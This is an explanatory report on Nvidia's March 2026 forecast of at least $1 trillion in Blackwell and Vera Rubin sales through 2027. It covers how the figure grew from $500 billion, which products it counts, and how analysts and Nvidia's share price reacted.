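# Nvidia's March 2026 forecast of $1 trillion in Blackwell and Vera Rubin sales through 2027

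## Nvidia, its AI systems and the March 2026 keynote

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips and computers that run many of the world's largest AI models. On March 16, 2026, co-founder Jensen Huang, who was chief executive at the time, said the company expected at least $1 trillion in sales of its Blackwell and Vera Rubin AI systems from calendar 2025 through 2027. In October 2025 he had given a figure of $500 billion through 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

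On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned from the company and that Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, would serve as interim chief executive.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, was founded in 1993 and started out in graphics for personal computers. Its central product is still the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An ordinary processor (a CPU) works through a program largely one step at a time, while a GPU has thousands of small cores that do the same kind of calculation on many numbers at once. This suits video games, which must compute the color of millions of points on a screen, and neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, which consist mostly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions.

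In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use a GPU for work other than graphics. Huang recalled in his keynote that CUDA consumed most of Nvidia's profits when the company could not afford the expense (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won the ImageNet contest in image recognition. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, NVIDIA (2026) calls that win the "Big Bang" of AI.

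Most of Nvidia's products now go into data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to run online services and AI models. Nvidia sells GPUs on boards or modules that fit into other companies' servers. It also makes CPUs, beginning with Grace in 2023, and the switches, adapters and cables that carry data between machines. This networking business grew out of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox and brought in more than $31 billion in fiscal 2026. Nvidia's largest systems are complete racks, cabinets of GPUs, CPUs and networking equipment sold as one machine. Much of its software comes with the hardware, though it sells some under license. Nvidia owns no chip factories; contractors make its chips and assemble its systems.

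Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's total revenue was $60.9 billion in fiscal 2024. Two years later, it was three and a half times that. Data centers account for nearly all of the increase. NVIDIA (2025) reported $35.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion, about 93% of its total revenue. The shares and the last column in the table were calculated from the published totals.

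| Period | Total revenue | Data center revenue | Data center share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 (to January 26, 2025) | $130.5 billion | $115.2 billion | 88% | $15.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 (to January 25, 2026) | $215.9 billion | $194 billion | 90% | $22 billion |
| Quarter to January 26, 2025 | $39.3 billion | $35.6 billion | 91% | $3.7 billion |
| Quarter to January 25, 2026 | $68.1 billion | $62.3 billion | 91% | $5.8 billion |
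| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 93% | $8.2 billion |

Nvidia's sales outside the data center, mainly from its older businesses in gaming, professional graphics and cars, more than doubled over the seven quarters from January 2025 to October 2026. Data center sales grew faster, tripling over the same period, so a forecast about Nvidia's AI systems has become very nearly a forecast about the whole company.

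### Blackwell, Vera Rubin and the NVL72 rack

Nvidia now tries to bring out new data center hardware every year, and it gives each generation a name. Blackwell, which it launched in 2024, made up most of its data center revenue in fiscal 2026. An improved version, Blackwell Ultra, began shipping in the middle of 2025. (Nvidia also puts the Blackwell name on gaming cards, which belong to a separate and much smaller business.)

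The next generation, Vera Rubin, pairs a CPU called Vera with a GPU called Rubin. It is named after the astronomer whose work revealed dark matter. At the time of the keynote, Nvidia expected production shipments in the second half of its fiscal 2027. When it reported results for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, it announced that the main Vera Rubin rack had shipped.

That rack is the NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet in which 72 GPUs work as one computer. Large buyers usually count their purchases in NVL72s. The Blackwell version also holds 36 Grace CPUs. "NVL" stands for NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, which lets any of the 72 exchange data with any other much faster than an ordinary network would. Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, linked GPUs this way in groups of eight.

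The link between GPUs matters because some large AI models do not fit on one GPU. Some have a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At four bits each, a compact format that Nvidia's recent chips support, those parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, while one Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. The model also needs room for the text it is working on. The operator therefore has to spread it over several GPUs, which must exchange intermediate results for every piece of output. If the link is slow, expensive chips sit idle. Nvidia says the GPUs in an NVL72 can exchange a total of 130 terabytes a second with Blackwell and 260 with Vera Rubin.

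Huang joked at the keynote that holding up a chip, as he did in the days of Hopper, now looked "adorable". The graphics-industry analyst Peddie (2026) wrote in *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* that Nvidia no longer sells GPUs but "compute factories". The name Vera Rubin covers seven chips and five kinds of rack: the NVL72, a rack of Vera CPUs, a storage rack, a networking rack, and a rack of chips that help produce answers faster, using technology Nvidia licensed from Groq. Any total for "Vera Rubin sales" therefore depends on which of these products are counted.

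Nvidia also presented two later products at the keynote. Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, links 144 GPUs in a newly designed rack. Feynman, the next generation, is planned for 2028, after the forecast period ends.

### What the machines do, and for whom

AI companies use these systems for training, which builds an AI model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. In both, the model processes tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that it reads and writes. Companies also measure and sell the use of their models in tokens, commonly at a price per million.

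The buyers and users fall into overlapping groups:

- A hyperscaler is one of the few largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.
- An AI cloud (or neocloud) is a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave and Nebius are examples.
- An AI lab is a company that develops frontier AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

An AI lab that needs computing power may buy Nvidia's systems directly or rent them from a hyperscaler or an AI cloud, which may have bought them through a server maker. Nvidia sells each rack once, to the first buyer in that chain. Its direct customers include equipment manufacturers, system integrators and distributors as well as the companies that will run the machines, so the companies that pay Nvidia are not necessarily the ones that use its chips.

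### From a customer's plan to recorded revenue

A large sale takes a long time, and a forecast of future sales can draw on any stage of it.

A customer first decides how much computing it wants, and then needs a building, electricity and money. Nvidia tells its investors that a shortage of any of these could hold back its revenue, and that new energy capacity takes years to build. Plans often become public at this stage, but Nvidia warns in its annual report that announcements by governments and companies of what they intend to buy are "often non-binding and may not result in committed volumes".

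Next the customer places a purchase order. An order is a stronger signal than a plan, but it is still not a sale. Nvidia lists among its risks that customers may cancel or defer orders, and says they have changed orders in the past.

Nvidia has at times waited more than twelve months for supplies, so it commits to buying them before customers order, based on its own forecasts. Some of these commitments cannot be cancelled. Nvidia has misjudged demand in both directions, sometimes running short of chips and sometimes being left with chips it could not sell at full price. Some years ago, people bought its gaming GPUs in bulk to mine the digital currency Ethereum, and Nvidia could not tell how much of its demand came from them. In 2022, Ethereum changed how it verifies transactions, demand from miners fell, and second-hand GPUs began competing with new ones.

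Last, the system ships, and Nvidia records the revenue when control of the product passes to its direct customer. If that customer is a server maker, Nvidia can record the sale before the rack is running in a data center. Payment is generally due shortly after delivery. Unlike revenue from products, income from support and extended warranties is spread over the period of service.

Nvidia's chief executive could forecast 2027 sales in March 2026 because customers order systems well before they ship. If a customer ordered that month and the system took a little over a year to arrive, the revenue would fall in the spring of 2027. Some of that year's sales would already have been on order, and more would have been plans that customers had discussed with Nvidia. The gap between order and shipment also means that a delay of a few months, whether in a chip factory or in a power connection, can push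 a genuine order from one year into the next.

### Nvidia's fiscal calendar

Huang gave his forecast in calendar years, but Nvidia reports in fiscal years, which end on the last Sunday of January and are numbered by the year in which they end. Fiscal 2026 ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026, so it matches calendar 2025 to within about four weeks. For example, the results Nvidia published on November 17, 2026 cover July 27 to October 25, 2026, which Nvidia calls the third quarter of fiscal 2027.

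On this calendar, the forecast covers roughly fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks instead of 52. The extra week falls in the fourth quarter, which will run for 14 weeks and end on January 31, 2027. If sales were even across the quarter, the extra week would add nearly 8% to its revenue, so comparisons with ordinary 13-week quarters should allow for it.

### The keynote at GTC

Nvidia presents its plans to programmers, suppliers and customers at GTC, short for GPU Technology Conference. The March 2026 conference ran from the 16th to the 19th in San Jose, California. NVIDIA (2026) expected more than 30,000 people from over 190 countries and scheduled more than 1,000 sessions across ten downtown venues.

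Huang spoke on the first morning at the SAP Center, the home arena of the San Jose Sharks ice hockey team. NVIDIA's live coverage (2026) described a capacity crowd, and The Next Web's *NVIDIA GTC 2026 opens today* (2026) put the online audience in the hundreds of thousands. The recording lasts two hours and nineteen minutes. For most of the first hour, Huang talked about CUDA, computer graphics, databases and the many industries that use Nvidia's software. He reached the trillion-dollar forecast after about 52 minutes, asked aloud whether the number made any sense, and promised to spend the rest of his time on the answer. He spent much of that time presenting new products.

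Many people in the audience had an interest in Nvidia's success because they worked for its suppliers or customers, and Huang congratulated them on their own record years. He also said that the financial industry had sent more people than any other, and that he hoped they were developers and not traders. The speech was partly a sales event, whereas a listed company normally issues guidance, its formal forecast to investors, when it publishes quarterly results. Nvidia's announcement of the conference included the usual legal notice that statements about the future do not guarantee performance.

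The audience could compare the forecast with recent results. On February 25, less than three weeks before the keynote, NVIDIA (2026) had reported record data center revenue of $62.3 billion for the quarter ending January 25, a pace of about $249 billion a year. Nvidia had also scheduled a session alongside the conference where investors and analysts could ask questions, at nine on the morning after the keynote.

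## What the $1 trillion counts and how it grew from $500 billion

The $1 trillion is a forecast of total Blackwell and Vera Rubin sales from January 2025 to December 2027. Nvidia had made nearly a quarter of those sales by the time Huang announced the figure in March 2026. The total excludes other data center products that Nvidia planned to sell in the same years. It includes both orders that customers had placed and purchases that Nvidia expected them to make.

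### Demand, orders and revenue

According to the transcript that Nvidia (2026) published, Huang said he had earlier seen "very high confidence demand and purchase orders" worth $500 billion for Blackwell and Vera Rubin through the end of 2026. He also called that $500 billion "an enormous amount of revenue". He then gave the new total, saying, "I see through 2027. At least $1 trillion." He did not specify whether the $1 trillion referred to demand, orders or revenue.

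The Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO heralds ‘inference inflection’ as next phase of AI boom* (2026) described the forecast as "$1 trillion in orders", while Axios described it as revenue. Nvidia's conference summary, *2026 Highlights* (2026), used "demand" for the $500 billion and "visibility" for the $1 trillion.

Nvidia uses "visibility" to mean the future sales it can foresee from orders and customers' plans. Its accounts record only revenue as sales. Huang gave his fullest description of the total in meetings with analysts the same week, where, according to the technology research firm Constellation Research, he spoke of "strong visibility, demand forecast, purchase orders of $1 trillion plus". The total therefore combines a forecast with actual orders. Neither Huang nor Kress gave the proportions when they presented the total, though investors could judge the risk much better if they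 knew them.

Huang's $1 trillion total is broader than a backlog, which is the value of orders a company has received but not yet filled. It also includes systems that Nvidia delivered and recorded as revenue in 2025, and purchases for which no order yet existed. In October 2025, according to the keynote transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), Huang said that half a trillion dollars of business was "on the books". That sum included millions of GPUs that Nvidia had already shipped.

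Expected orders sometimes fail to arrive. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress told investors that sizable purchase orders for the H20, a Hopper chip for the Chinese market, "never materialized in the quarter".

Nvidia's formal guidance is much more precise than Huang's $1 trillion total. In February 2026 the company forecast revenue of $78.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, across all its products for the quarter then under way, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. Huang's total covers three years and two product generations, and the words "at least" mean it has a minimum but no maximum. Investors can check a quarter's guidance within about three months, but the last results that bear on the $1 trillion will come out in early 2028.

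### From October 2025 to May 2026

Nvidia's executives stated the figure many times in seven months, seldom in the same words.

| Date | Occasion | Total | Period | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | GTC keynote, Washington | $500 billion | Through 2026 | "Visibility"; business "on the books" |
| November 19, 2025 | Earnings call | $500 billion | Start of 2025 to end of 2026 | "Visibility" to revenue; "forecast" |
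| March 16, 2026 | GTC keynote, San Jose | At least $1 trillion | Through 2027 | "Demand and purchase orders" and "revenue", both said of the $500 billion |
| March 17, 2026 | Press conference | "Likely to be larger than $1 trillion" | By the end of 2027 | Revenue opportunity |
| May 20, 2026 | Earnings call | $1 trillion | 2025 through calendar 2027 | Revenue "we foresee" |

Huang introduced the $500 billion figure in his keynote at Nvidia's first GTC in Washington. He said Nvidia was probably the first technology company in history with visibility into half a trillion dollars of "cumulative Blackwell and early ramps of Rubin". Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Downplays AI Bubble Fears as He Enlists New Partners* (2025) reported the figure the same day as revenue that the latest chips were on track to generate.

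He then confused matters by saying that the half trillion belonged to "the next five quarters", as though none of it had shipped. But he also said that Nvidia had already shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, and he put the total for Blackwell and the early part of Rubin at 20 million. (He counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs. Counted by package, as Nvidia does when it says an NVL72 has 72 GPUs, the total would be about 10 million.) $500 billion divided by 20 million GPUs is $25,000 each, including whatever other equipment the total covers. At that average, the 6 million GPUs already shipped were worth $150 billion, which leaves $350 billion to come.

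Kress confirmed this reading three weeks later, when she said on the November call that the half trillion ran "from the start of this year through the end of calendar year 2026". Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked whether Nvidia had shipped $150 billion of it and had $350 billion left for the next 14 months or so, and she said that was correct. Fortune's *Nvidia says it has visibility to a half a trillion dollars* (2025) nevertheless introduced the figure as a forecast for the next 14 months, just before quoting Kress's dates. Spread over five quarters, the remaining $350 billion comes to $70 billion a quarter. The full $500 billion would come to $100 billion a quarter, about twice the quarterly data center revenue that Nvidia had just reported.

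The $150 billion does not closely match Nvidia's accounts. Data center revenue for the three quarters from January 27 to October 26, 2025 was $131.4 billion, including some Hopper sales. Huang had spoken of roughly the first four quarters of Blackwell production, so the figure may include sales from late 2024. It may also be a loose rounding of Nvidia's revenue from all products in those three quarters, which was $147.8 billion. The gap of nearly $20 billion is small relative to a $1 trillion forecast, but mismatches of this size are likely when reconciling these totals with published results.

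In November Kress also said of the $500 billion that "the number will grow," and she named two agreements that would add to it. One, with Saudi Arabia, covered 400,000 to 600,000 more GPUs over three years. At the October average, these would be worth $10 billion to $30 billion, depending on whether she was counting single GPUs or packages. The other, with Anthropic, was initially for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity. Huang estimated that a gigawatt of Blackwell systems includes roughly $30 billion of Nvidia equipment. Together the two agreements might bring in $40 billion to $60 billion, though some of that would come after 2026.

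The $500 billion did not include Nvidia's much larger agreement with OpenAI. The two companies had signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, which would come to about $300 billion at Huang's rate. In early December, Kress said that the $500 billion included none of the work under negotiation, according to Deep News' *NVIDIA CFO Clarifies $500 Billion Chip Orders Exclude OpenAI Deal* (2025). OpenAI was already using Nvidia's chips through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and her remark did not exclude those companies' purchases. When Huang announced the $1 trillion, he did not say whether it included the OpenAI agreement.

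Nvidia reported its next results on February 25, 2026. The written commentary from Kress's office includes guidance for only one quarter and a remark that Nvidia had secured enough inventory and manufacturing capacity "to meet demand beyond the next several quarters", but no multi-year total.

On March 16 Huang said that he had given the $500 billion figure "last year at this time", but he had given it on October 28, less than five months earlier. Bloomberg's report from that day confirms the date, as does a November CNBC story, which Newsio's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang surprised investors with a half a trillion forecast* (2025) reprinted. Huang partly corrected himself a few sentences later, when he described the new total as coming "a few short months" after the Washington conference, whose name the transcript garbles. Nvidia's own summary of the event still repeats the error, placing the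 $500 billion "one year ago", and Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*, in Fortune's technology newsletter, that Huang had given the figure at the previous year's conference.

The forecast doubled in under five months, though the wrong date makes it look like twelve. It doubled only because Huang also moved the end of the forecast period from 2026 to 2027, so neither interval gives a meaningful growth rate.

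At a press conference the day after the keynote, Huang said the opportunity was "likely to be larger than $1 trillion" by the end of 2027, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion* (Nellis and Cherney, 2026). "Likely" is slightly weaker than the "at least" he had used the day before, but he was plainly still treating the figure as a minimum. He told the analysts that the number was neither a "floating point" nor accurate to "94 digits", and that it was $1 trillion "plus".

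Kress brought the $1 trillion figure into Nvidia's regular reporting in May, in her prepared remarks on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Shortly after giving guidance of $91 billion for the next quarter, she said that Nvidia's work with its suppliers gave it "full confidence" in the figure. This is the clearest version of the forecast because she called it revenue and gave both ends of the period, 2025 and calendar 2027. Unlike Nvidia's quarterly guidance, it came without a range or figures for expected margins and expenses. Under the legal notice at the start of the call, both the forecast and the guidance held as of that day, and Nvidia accepted no duty to update them except where the law required it.

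### Where the other $500 billion comes from

Both totals start in January 2025, so the October forecast already covered two of the three years in the March one. Oreskovic noticed this on the chart Huang showed during the keynote and pointed out that Huang was announcing an additional $500 billion of business, not an additional $1 trillion.

Nearly all of the additional $500 billion must come from two places. One is the whole of 2027, which the October forecast did not cover. The other is any rise since October in what Nvidia expected to sell in 2026. (The difference between actual and expected sales in the last weeks of 2025 also counts, but it is small by comparison.)

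Huang did not divide the total by year when he announced it, but Nvidia's accounts allow an estimate. Data center revenue was $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which is close to calendar 2025. If that figure approximates Blackwell sales in 2025, the October forecast left about $306 billion for 2026, and the March forecast left about $806 billion for 2026 and 2027 together. The table shows three possible splits of the $806 billion. The figures in the first column are assumptions, and Nvidia published none of them.

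| Sales in 2026 | Increase over the October forecast | Sales left for 2027 | Growth from 2026 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $306 billion | None | $500 billion | 63% |
| $350 billion | $44 billion | $456 billion | 30% |
| $403 billion | $97 billion | $403 billion | None |

The $1 trillion is thus compatible with either very fast growth in 2027 or none, depending on how much of the increase belonged to 2026. Since Huang said "at least", sales in either year could be higher than the table shows without contradicting him.

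The row with no increase was already the least likely in March, because Kress had said in November that more orders for 2026 were on the way, and by May it was out of date. Nvidia reported $75 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in April 2026 and forecast total revenue of $91 billion for the next quarter. If its other businesses stayed at $6.4 billion, data center revenue would be about $85 billion that quarter. Two more quarters at that level would bring data center revenue for the fiscal year to about $329 billion.

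Fiscal 2026 leaves out most of January 2025, which makes the estimate for 2025 too low. Nvidia took in about $10 billion of data center revenue in those weeks if sales were even across the quarter. The estimate also includes Hopper sales, which do not belong in the total, and this partly offsets the missing weeks. Hopper brought in about $2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025; Kress's commentary gives no amount for the year.

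Based on its accounts, Nvidia had sold about $234 billion of the $1 trillion by the day of the keynote and had about $766 billion left to sell. The amount sold includes $193.7 billion from fiscal 2026 and about $40 billion from the first seven weeks of the new fiscal year, assuming that quarter's $75 billion in data center revenue came in evenly.

To reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, Nvidia would need to average about $106 billion of these sales per quarter for almost two years. That is about 70% more than the $62.3 billion it made in the quarter that ended in January 2026, its best up to then. The target is demanding, but much less so than $1 trillion in entirely new sales, which would have required nearly $140 billion per quarter.

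### What the total includes

Huang told the analysts he had limited the figure to Blackwell and Rubin so he could compare it with the earlier $500 billion figure, which he gave before Nvidia had many of its newer products. The table shows what he and others said about each product.

| Product | In the $1 trillion? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin GPUs and the systems built around them | Yes | Every statement of the figure |
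| Vera processors inside Vera Rubin systems | Apparently yes | They are part of the system, and Nvidia charges for them |
| Vera processors sold on their own | No | Huang, in March and May |
| Racks that use technology from Groq | No | Huang, in March; Reuters |
| Rubin Ultra and Feynman | No | Huang, in March |
| Rubin CPX, a processor for long inputs | Apparently no | An analyst's question in May, which Huang did not correct |
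| Hopper | No | Older than both named generations |
| Networking | Accounts conflict | See below |

Of the products excluded from the $1 trillion, Rubin Ultra could matter most by the end of the period, because Nvidia planned to release it in 2027. Customers who bought it late that year might otherwise have bought Rubin, so its sales could reduce the $1 trillion total without reducing Nvidia's overall sales. If Rubin started slowly and customers kept buying Blackwell instead, the total would fall only by however much less they spent, since it counts both generations.

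Sales of Vera on its own are easier to count as an addition to the $1 trillion, at least in Nvidia's view. Kress said in May that the company had visibility to nearly $20 billion in "total CPU revenue" that year. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked whether this overlapped with the processors inside Vera Rubin. Huang answered that the $20 billion was for standalone processors only. That does not quite match Kress's wording, but if Huang is right, Nvidia expected almost $20 billion in 2026 from a product that the $1 trillion leaves out. He also described versions of Vera for storage and security, but did not say whether the $1 trillion includes them.

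When presenting the $1 trillion, neither Huang nor Kress said outright that it assumed no revenue from data center computing products in China. Nvidia made that assumption in its February and May guidance, but each forecast covered only a single quarter. In October, Huang had said that his comparison between Blackwell and Hopper excluded China. The US government had approved licenses for sales of the H200 to Chinese customers, but the H200 is a Hopper chip, so those sales would fall outside the total in any case.

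Nellis and Cherney reported on March 17 that the $1 trillion estimate left out Nvidia's networking chips and the processors based on Groq's technology. The CNBC story that Newsio reprinted had described the $500 billion as including "related parts like networking". If both reports are right, the two totals cover different products, although Huang told the analysts that he had chosen what to count so that they would match.

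Nvidia's numbers support the CNBC account of the $500 billion. When Moore asked in November about progress toward it, Kress answered that Nvidia had "shipped $50 billion this quarter". Data center revenue that quarter was $51.2 billion, with $43.0 billion from computing products and $8.2 billion from networking. Subtracting the $2 billion or so from Hopper leaves about $49 billion with networking and about $41 billion without it. Only the figure with networking rounds to Kress's $50 billion.

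The best evidence that the $1 trillion includes networking is that Huang did not name it among the products he listed for the analysts as outside the total. In May, James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked him which sales might come on top of the $1 trillion. Huang listed a growing share of the computing behind frontier AI models, then standalone Vera processors, then the Groq-based racks. Networking had just brought in $15 billion in one quarter, a pace of $60 billion a year, which was three times what he expected from Vera. It would have been the obvious item to mention if it were outside the total.

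It is therefore more likely than not that the $1 trillion includes networking, as the calculations above assume. The Reuters report contradicts this, though Nellis and Cherney did not quote the words they based it on. Huang may have meant to exclude only networking equipment that customers buy separately, not the NVLink connections inside each rack. None of his statements confirm this, and Kress's $50 billion for the October quarter makes such an exclusion unlikely in the earlier figure.

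Whether the $1 trillion includes networking makes a difference of roughly $240 billion. Networking made up about a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2026. If the $1 trillion covered only computing products and networking kept that share through 2027, Huang's forecast would imply total data center revenue of about $1.24 trillion over the three years.

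## How investors and analysts read the forecast

Huang's $1 trillion figure moved Nvidia's share price very little. Analysts already expected the company's data center business to bring in $950 billion to $970 billion over the same three years, so the figure was only slightly above their estimates. Several thought Nvidia would sell more than $1 trillion. The doubts were mostly about how much its customers would spend after 2027.

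### Nvidia's shares from March to May 2026

Nvidia's shares closed at $180.25 on Friday, March 13, International Business Times (2026) reported. On Monday they rose nearly 5%, to their high for the day, just after Huang gave the $1 trillion figure, according to Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang boldly claims* (2026). But by the close they were below their price at the start of the keynote, Sherwood News noted in *Nvidia keeps giving Wall Street everything it wants* (2026).

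Nvidia's shares closed up 1.65% on the day, at $183.22, according to J2T's *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026). Reuters's *Wall Street ends higher as traders return to AI stocks* (2026) gives a rise of 1.6%, which fits the closing prices, but its *Nvidia bets on AI inference as chip revenue opportunity hits $1 trillion* (2026) gives 1.2%, which does not. Some accounts give a rise of about 2%, which was below the day's peak and matches the price at 3:05 p.m. in New York, about an hour before the close, in Briefing.com's *NVIDIA sports solid gain as GTC conference kicks off* (2026).

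| Time | Share price | Change from March 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Close, March 13 | $180.25 | |
| High on March 16, just after Huang gave the figure | About $189 | Nearly +5% |
| 3:05 p.m. in New York, March 16 | $183.86 | +2.0% |
| Close, March 16 | $183.22 | +1.65% |
| Close, March 17 | About $182 | +0.9% |
| Close, March 27 | $167.46 | −7.1% |

(The two approximate prices were calculated from reported percentage changes.)

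Most other shares also rose on March 16. The S&P 500 gained 1.01% and its technology sector gained 1.39%, so Nvidia's shares rose only about a quarter of a percentage point more than the sector.

The shares fell over the next two weeks, closing at $167.46 on March 27, according to *Stock Market Today, March 27* (2026), nearly 9% below their close on the day of the keynote. The forecast probably didn't cause the fall. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s PE sinks to seven-year low as war and AI angst weigh* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed it to the US and Israeli war on Iran, which had raised fears of inflation and higher interest rates, and to worries that AI spending by Nvidia's customers was taking too long to pay off.

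Nvidia's share price recovered in the spring, taking its market value from about $4 trillion at the end of March to about $5.4 trillion in late May, according to Webull. Yet *Nvidia Stock Trades Flat Despite $1 Trillion Sales Target* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the shares barely moved when Nvidia repeated the forecast with its May results and announced an $80 billion share buyback. UBS analyst Tim Arcuri described investors' mood as "marked apathy". Investors were moving money into other companies that stood to gain from AI, such as Intel, whose shares had more than tripled that year.

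### What analysts already expected

Analysts at banks and research firms estimate companies' future sales and profits. Data companies such as Visible Alpha and FactSet collect these estimates and publish the average, known as the consensus. Investors have usually taken the consensus into account before a company announces its figures, so the share price tends to respond to the difference between those figures and the consensus.

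On March 12, four days before the keynote, the consensus for Nvidia's data center revenue in fiscal 2027 was $336.7 billion, according to S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026). FactSet's consensus for 2027 was about $443 billion, as Wallstreetcn reported in *Jensen Huang calls out "1 trillion"* (2026). Adding these two estimates to the $193.7 billion that Nvidia earned in fiscal 2026 gives $973 billion. This sum combines estimates from two data companies and treats fiscal years as calendar years, but three published totals are close to it.

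Visible Alpha's consensus for the three years was about $965 billion, according to a column by the Wall Street Journal's Dan Gallagher that Low (2026) reposted as *Why Nvidia's Stock Has Flatlined Since Its $1 Trillion Forecast*. Bank of America used about $970 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street Commentary GTC* (2026). The bank Truist put the consensus at about $950 billion, according to the financial news site Parameter.

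| Estimate | Expected data center revenue, 2025 to 2027 | How far $1 trillion exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Truist | $950 billion | $50 billion (5.3%) |
| Visible Alpha | $965 billion | $35 billion (3.6%) |
| Bank of America | $970 billion | $30 billion (3.1%) |
| Sum of the yearly figures | $973 billion | $27 billion (2.7%) |

Since Nvidia had already made its 2025 sales, the whole difference applies to 2026 and 2027. It would raise expected sales in those two years by about 3% to 7%.

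Most of the doubling came from the added year, 2027, for which analysts already had estimates. They had also raised their estimates for fiscal 2027 by about $21 billion after Nvidia's February results. Gallagher added that the largest technology companies had announced their capital spending plans over the previous couple of months, so it was already fairly clear who would benefit most. By Bank of America's numbers, Huang's $500 billion forecast in October was a bigger surprise, exceeding the analyst consensus of about $450 billion by 11%.

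By a rough calculation, the extra sales were worth little to shareholders. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $43.0 billion on revenue of $68.1 billion, or about 63 cents on each dollar (Barchart, 2026). At that rate, an additional $35 billion of sales would bring in about $22 billion of profit, about 0.5% of Nvidia's market value, which was then about $4.4 trillion. Investors had reason to pay much more for the shares only if they thought the forecast pointed to higher sales after 2027 as well.

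The comparison understates the difference somewhat, because the consensus covers everything Nvidia sells to data centers and the $1 trillion does not. Analysts said Nvidia had clarified that the figure includes the networking equipment that goes with Blackwell and Rubin, Sherwood News reported. The figure excludes the standalone Vera processor, but according to Bank of America, the consensus did not yet include it either. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan calculated that Huang's figure implied at least $50 billion to $70 billion more data center revenue in 2026 and 2027 than the consensus, or about 6% to 9%.

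### Analysts who expected more than $1 trillion

Chris Caso of Wolfe Research called the figure "more of a floor than a ceiling", as Phillips (2026) reported in *Wolfe Research*. He expected the total to grow because customers could keep ordering systems for 2027 for many months, and he thought the consensus for 2027 was too low. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein argued similarly that Huang had described only what Nvidia could see in March, with seven quarters left until the end of 2027. He considered the shares far too cheap, calling them "almost absurdly valued".

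Some late orders, however, would only confirm purchases that Nvidia had already counted, so they would not add to the total. Caso's argument holds only to the extent that Nvidia was cautious in estimating what its customers would buy.

On March 27 Wells Fargo called the forecast "conservative by a lot" and said it expected sales in 2026 and 2027 to exceed the consensus by 15% to 20%. Applied to a consensus of about $780 billion for those two years, these percentages give a three-year total of about $1.09 trillion to $1.13 trillion. Barchart put the total at $1.15 trillion to $1.2 trillion, but it applied the percentages to the whole $1 trillion, which includes 2025 sales.

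Truist's analyst made a smaller change, raising his estimate of 2027 data center revenue from $439 billion to $468 billion. That is almost exactly what the $1 trillion forecast implies. If Nvidia sold $337 billion in 2026, the consensus estimate, about $470 billion would remain for 2027.

The research firm Morningstar, in its stock note *Nvidia*, went further, saying the forecast implied "much more than" $500 billion of data center revenue in fiscal 2028. The $1 trillion alone implies that only if sales in 2026 fall short of the consensus. Morningstar may also have been counting the excluded products, which it thought could be substantial. It raised its estimate of a share's value from $240 to $260, even though it lowered its estimates of Nvidia's long-term growth.

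Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley wrote that investors should treat any chip company's view of demand 24 months ahead with "a healthy dose of skepticism". But he thought it made sense that Nvidia could see its customers' plans, because land and electricity for data centers were so scarce that customers had to commit that far in advance.

Analysts' past estimates of Nvidia's revenue have proved too low, which supports those who expected more. The consensus estimate for total revenue in fiscal 2028 rose 63% in a year, from $294 billion to $480 billion, according to the investment research firm I/O Fund. It proved too low again in August 2026, when Nvidia forecast growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028 and analysts had expected 44%, S&P Global (2026) reported.

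### Analysts who saw little new, or doubted what would follow

Ruben Roy of Stifel thought Huang's update confirmed what investors already expected and gave them little reason to expect more. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research found the figure impressive in absolute terms but not much higher than the consensus. He also argued that Nvidia, with more than 80% of the AI chip market, had become so large that further growth would be harder. Neither predicted that Nvidia would miss the $1 trillion, and Roy still recommended buying the shares.

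Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen based his explanation mainly on Nvidia's size rather than the forecast. He wrote that investors in chip companies look for shares that could double, and for Nvidia that would mean a market value of about $9 trillion, roughly the combined annual output of Germany and India. Some investors had told him they saw more room for growth in Nvidia's suppliers.

Other analysts asked about the period after 2027, which the forecast does not cover. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum, said that Huang had not fully answered whether Nvidia had "another real upside leg" beyond the construction boom that investors had been paying for since 2024. Sebastien Naji of William Blair wrote that the conference "did little to address key investor concerns" about whether the hyperscalers could keep up their spending, Parameter reported. The hyperscalers were using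 up the cash from their own businesses and borrowing more. Richard Windsor, an independent analyst, doubted that Nvidia's customers would earn enough from its machines. He wrote that Blackwell was supposed to improve their profits, but competition had pushed down the price of computing power and their revenue had stagnated.

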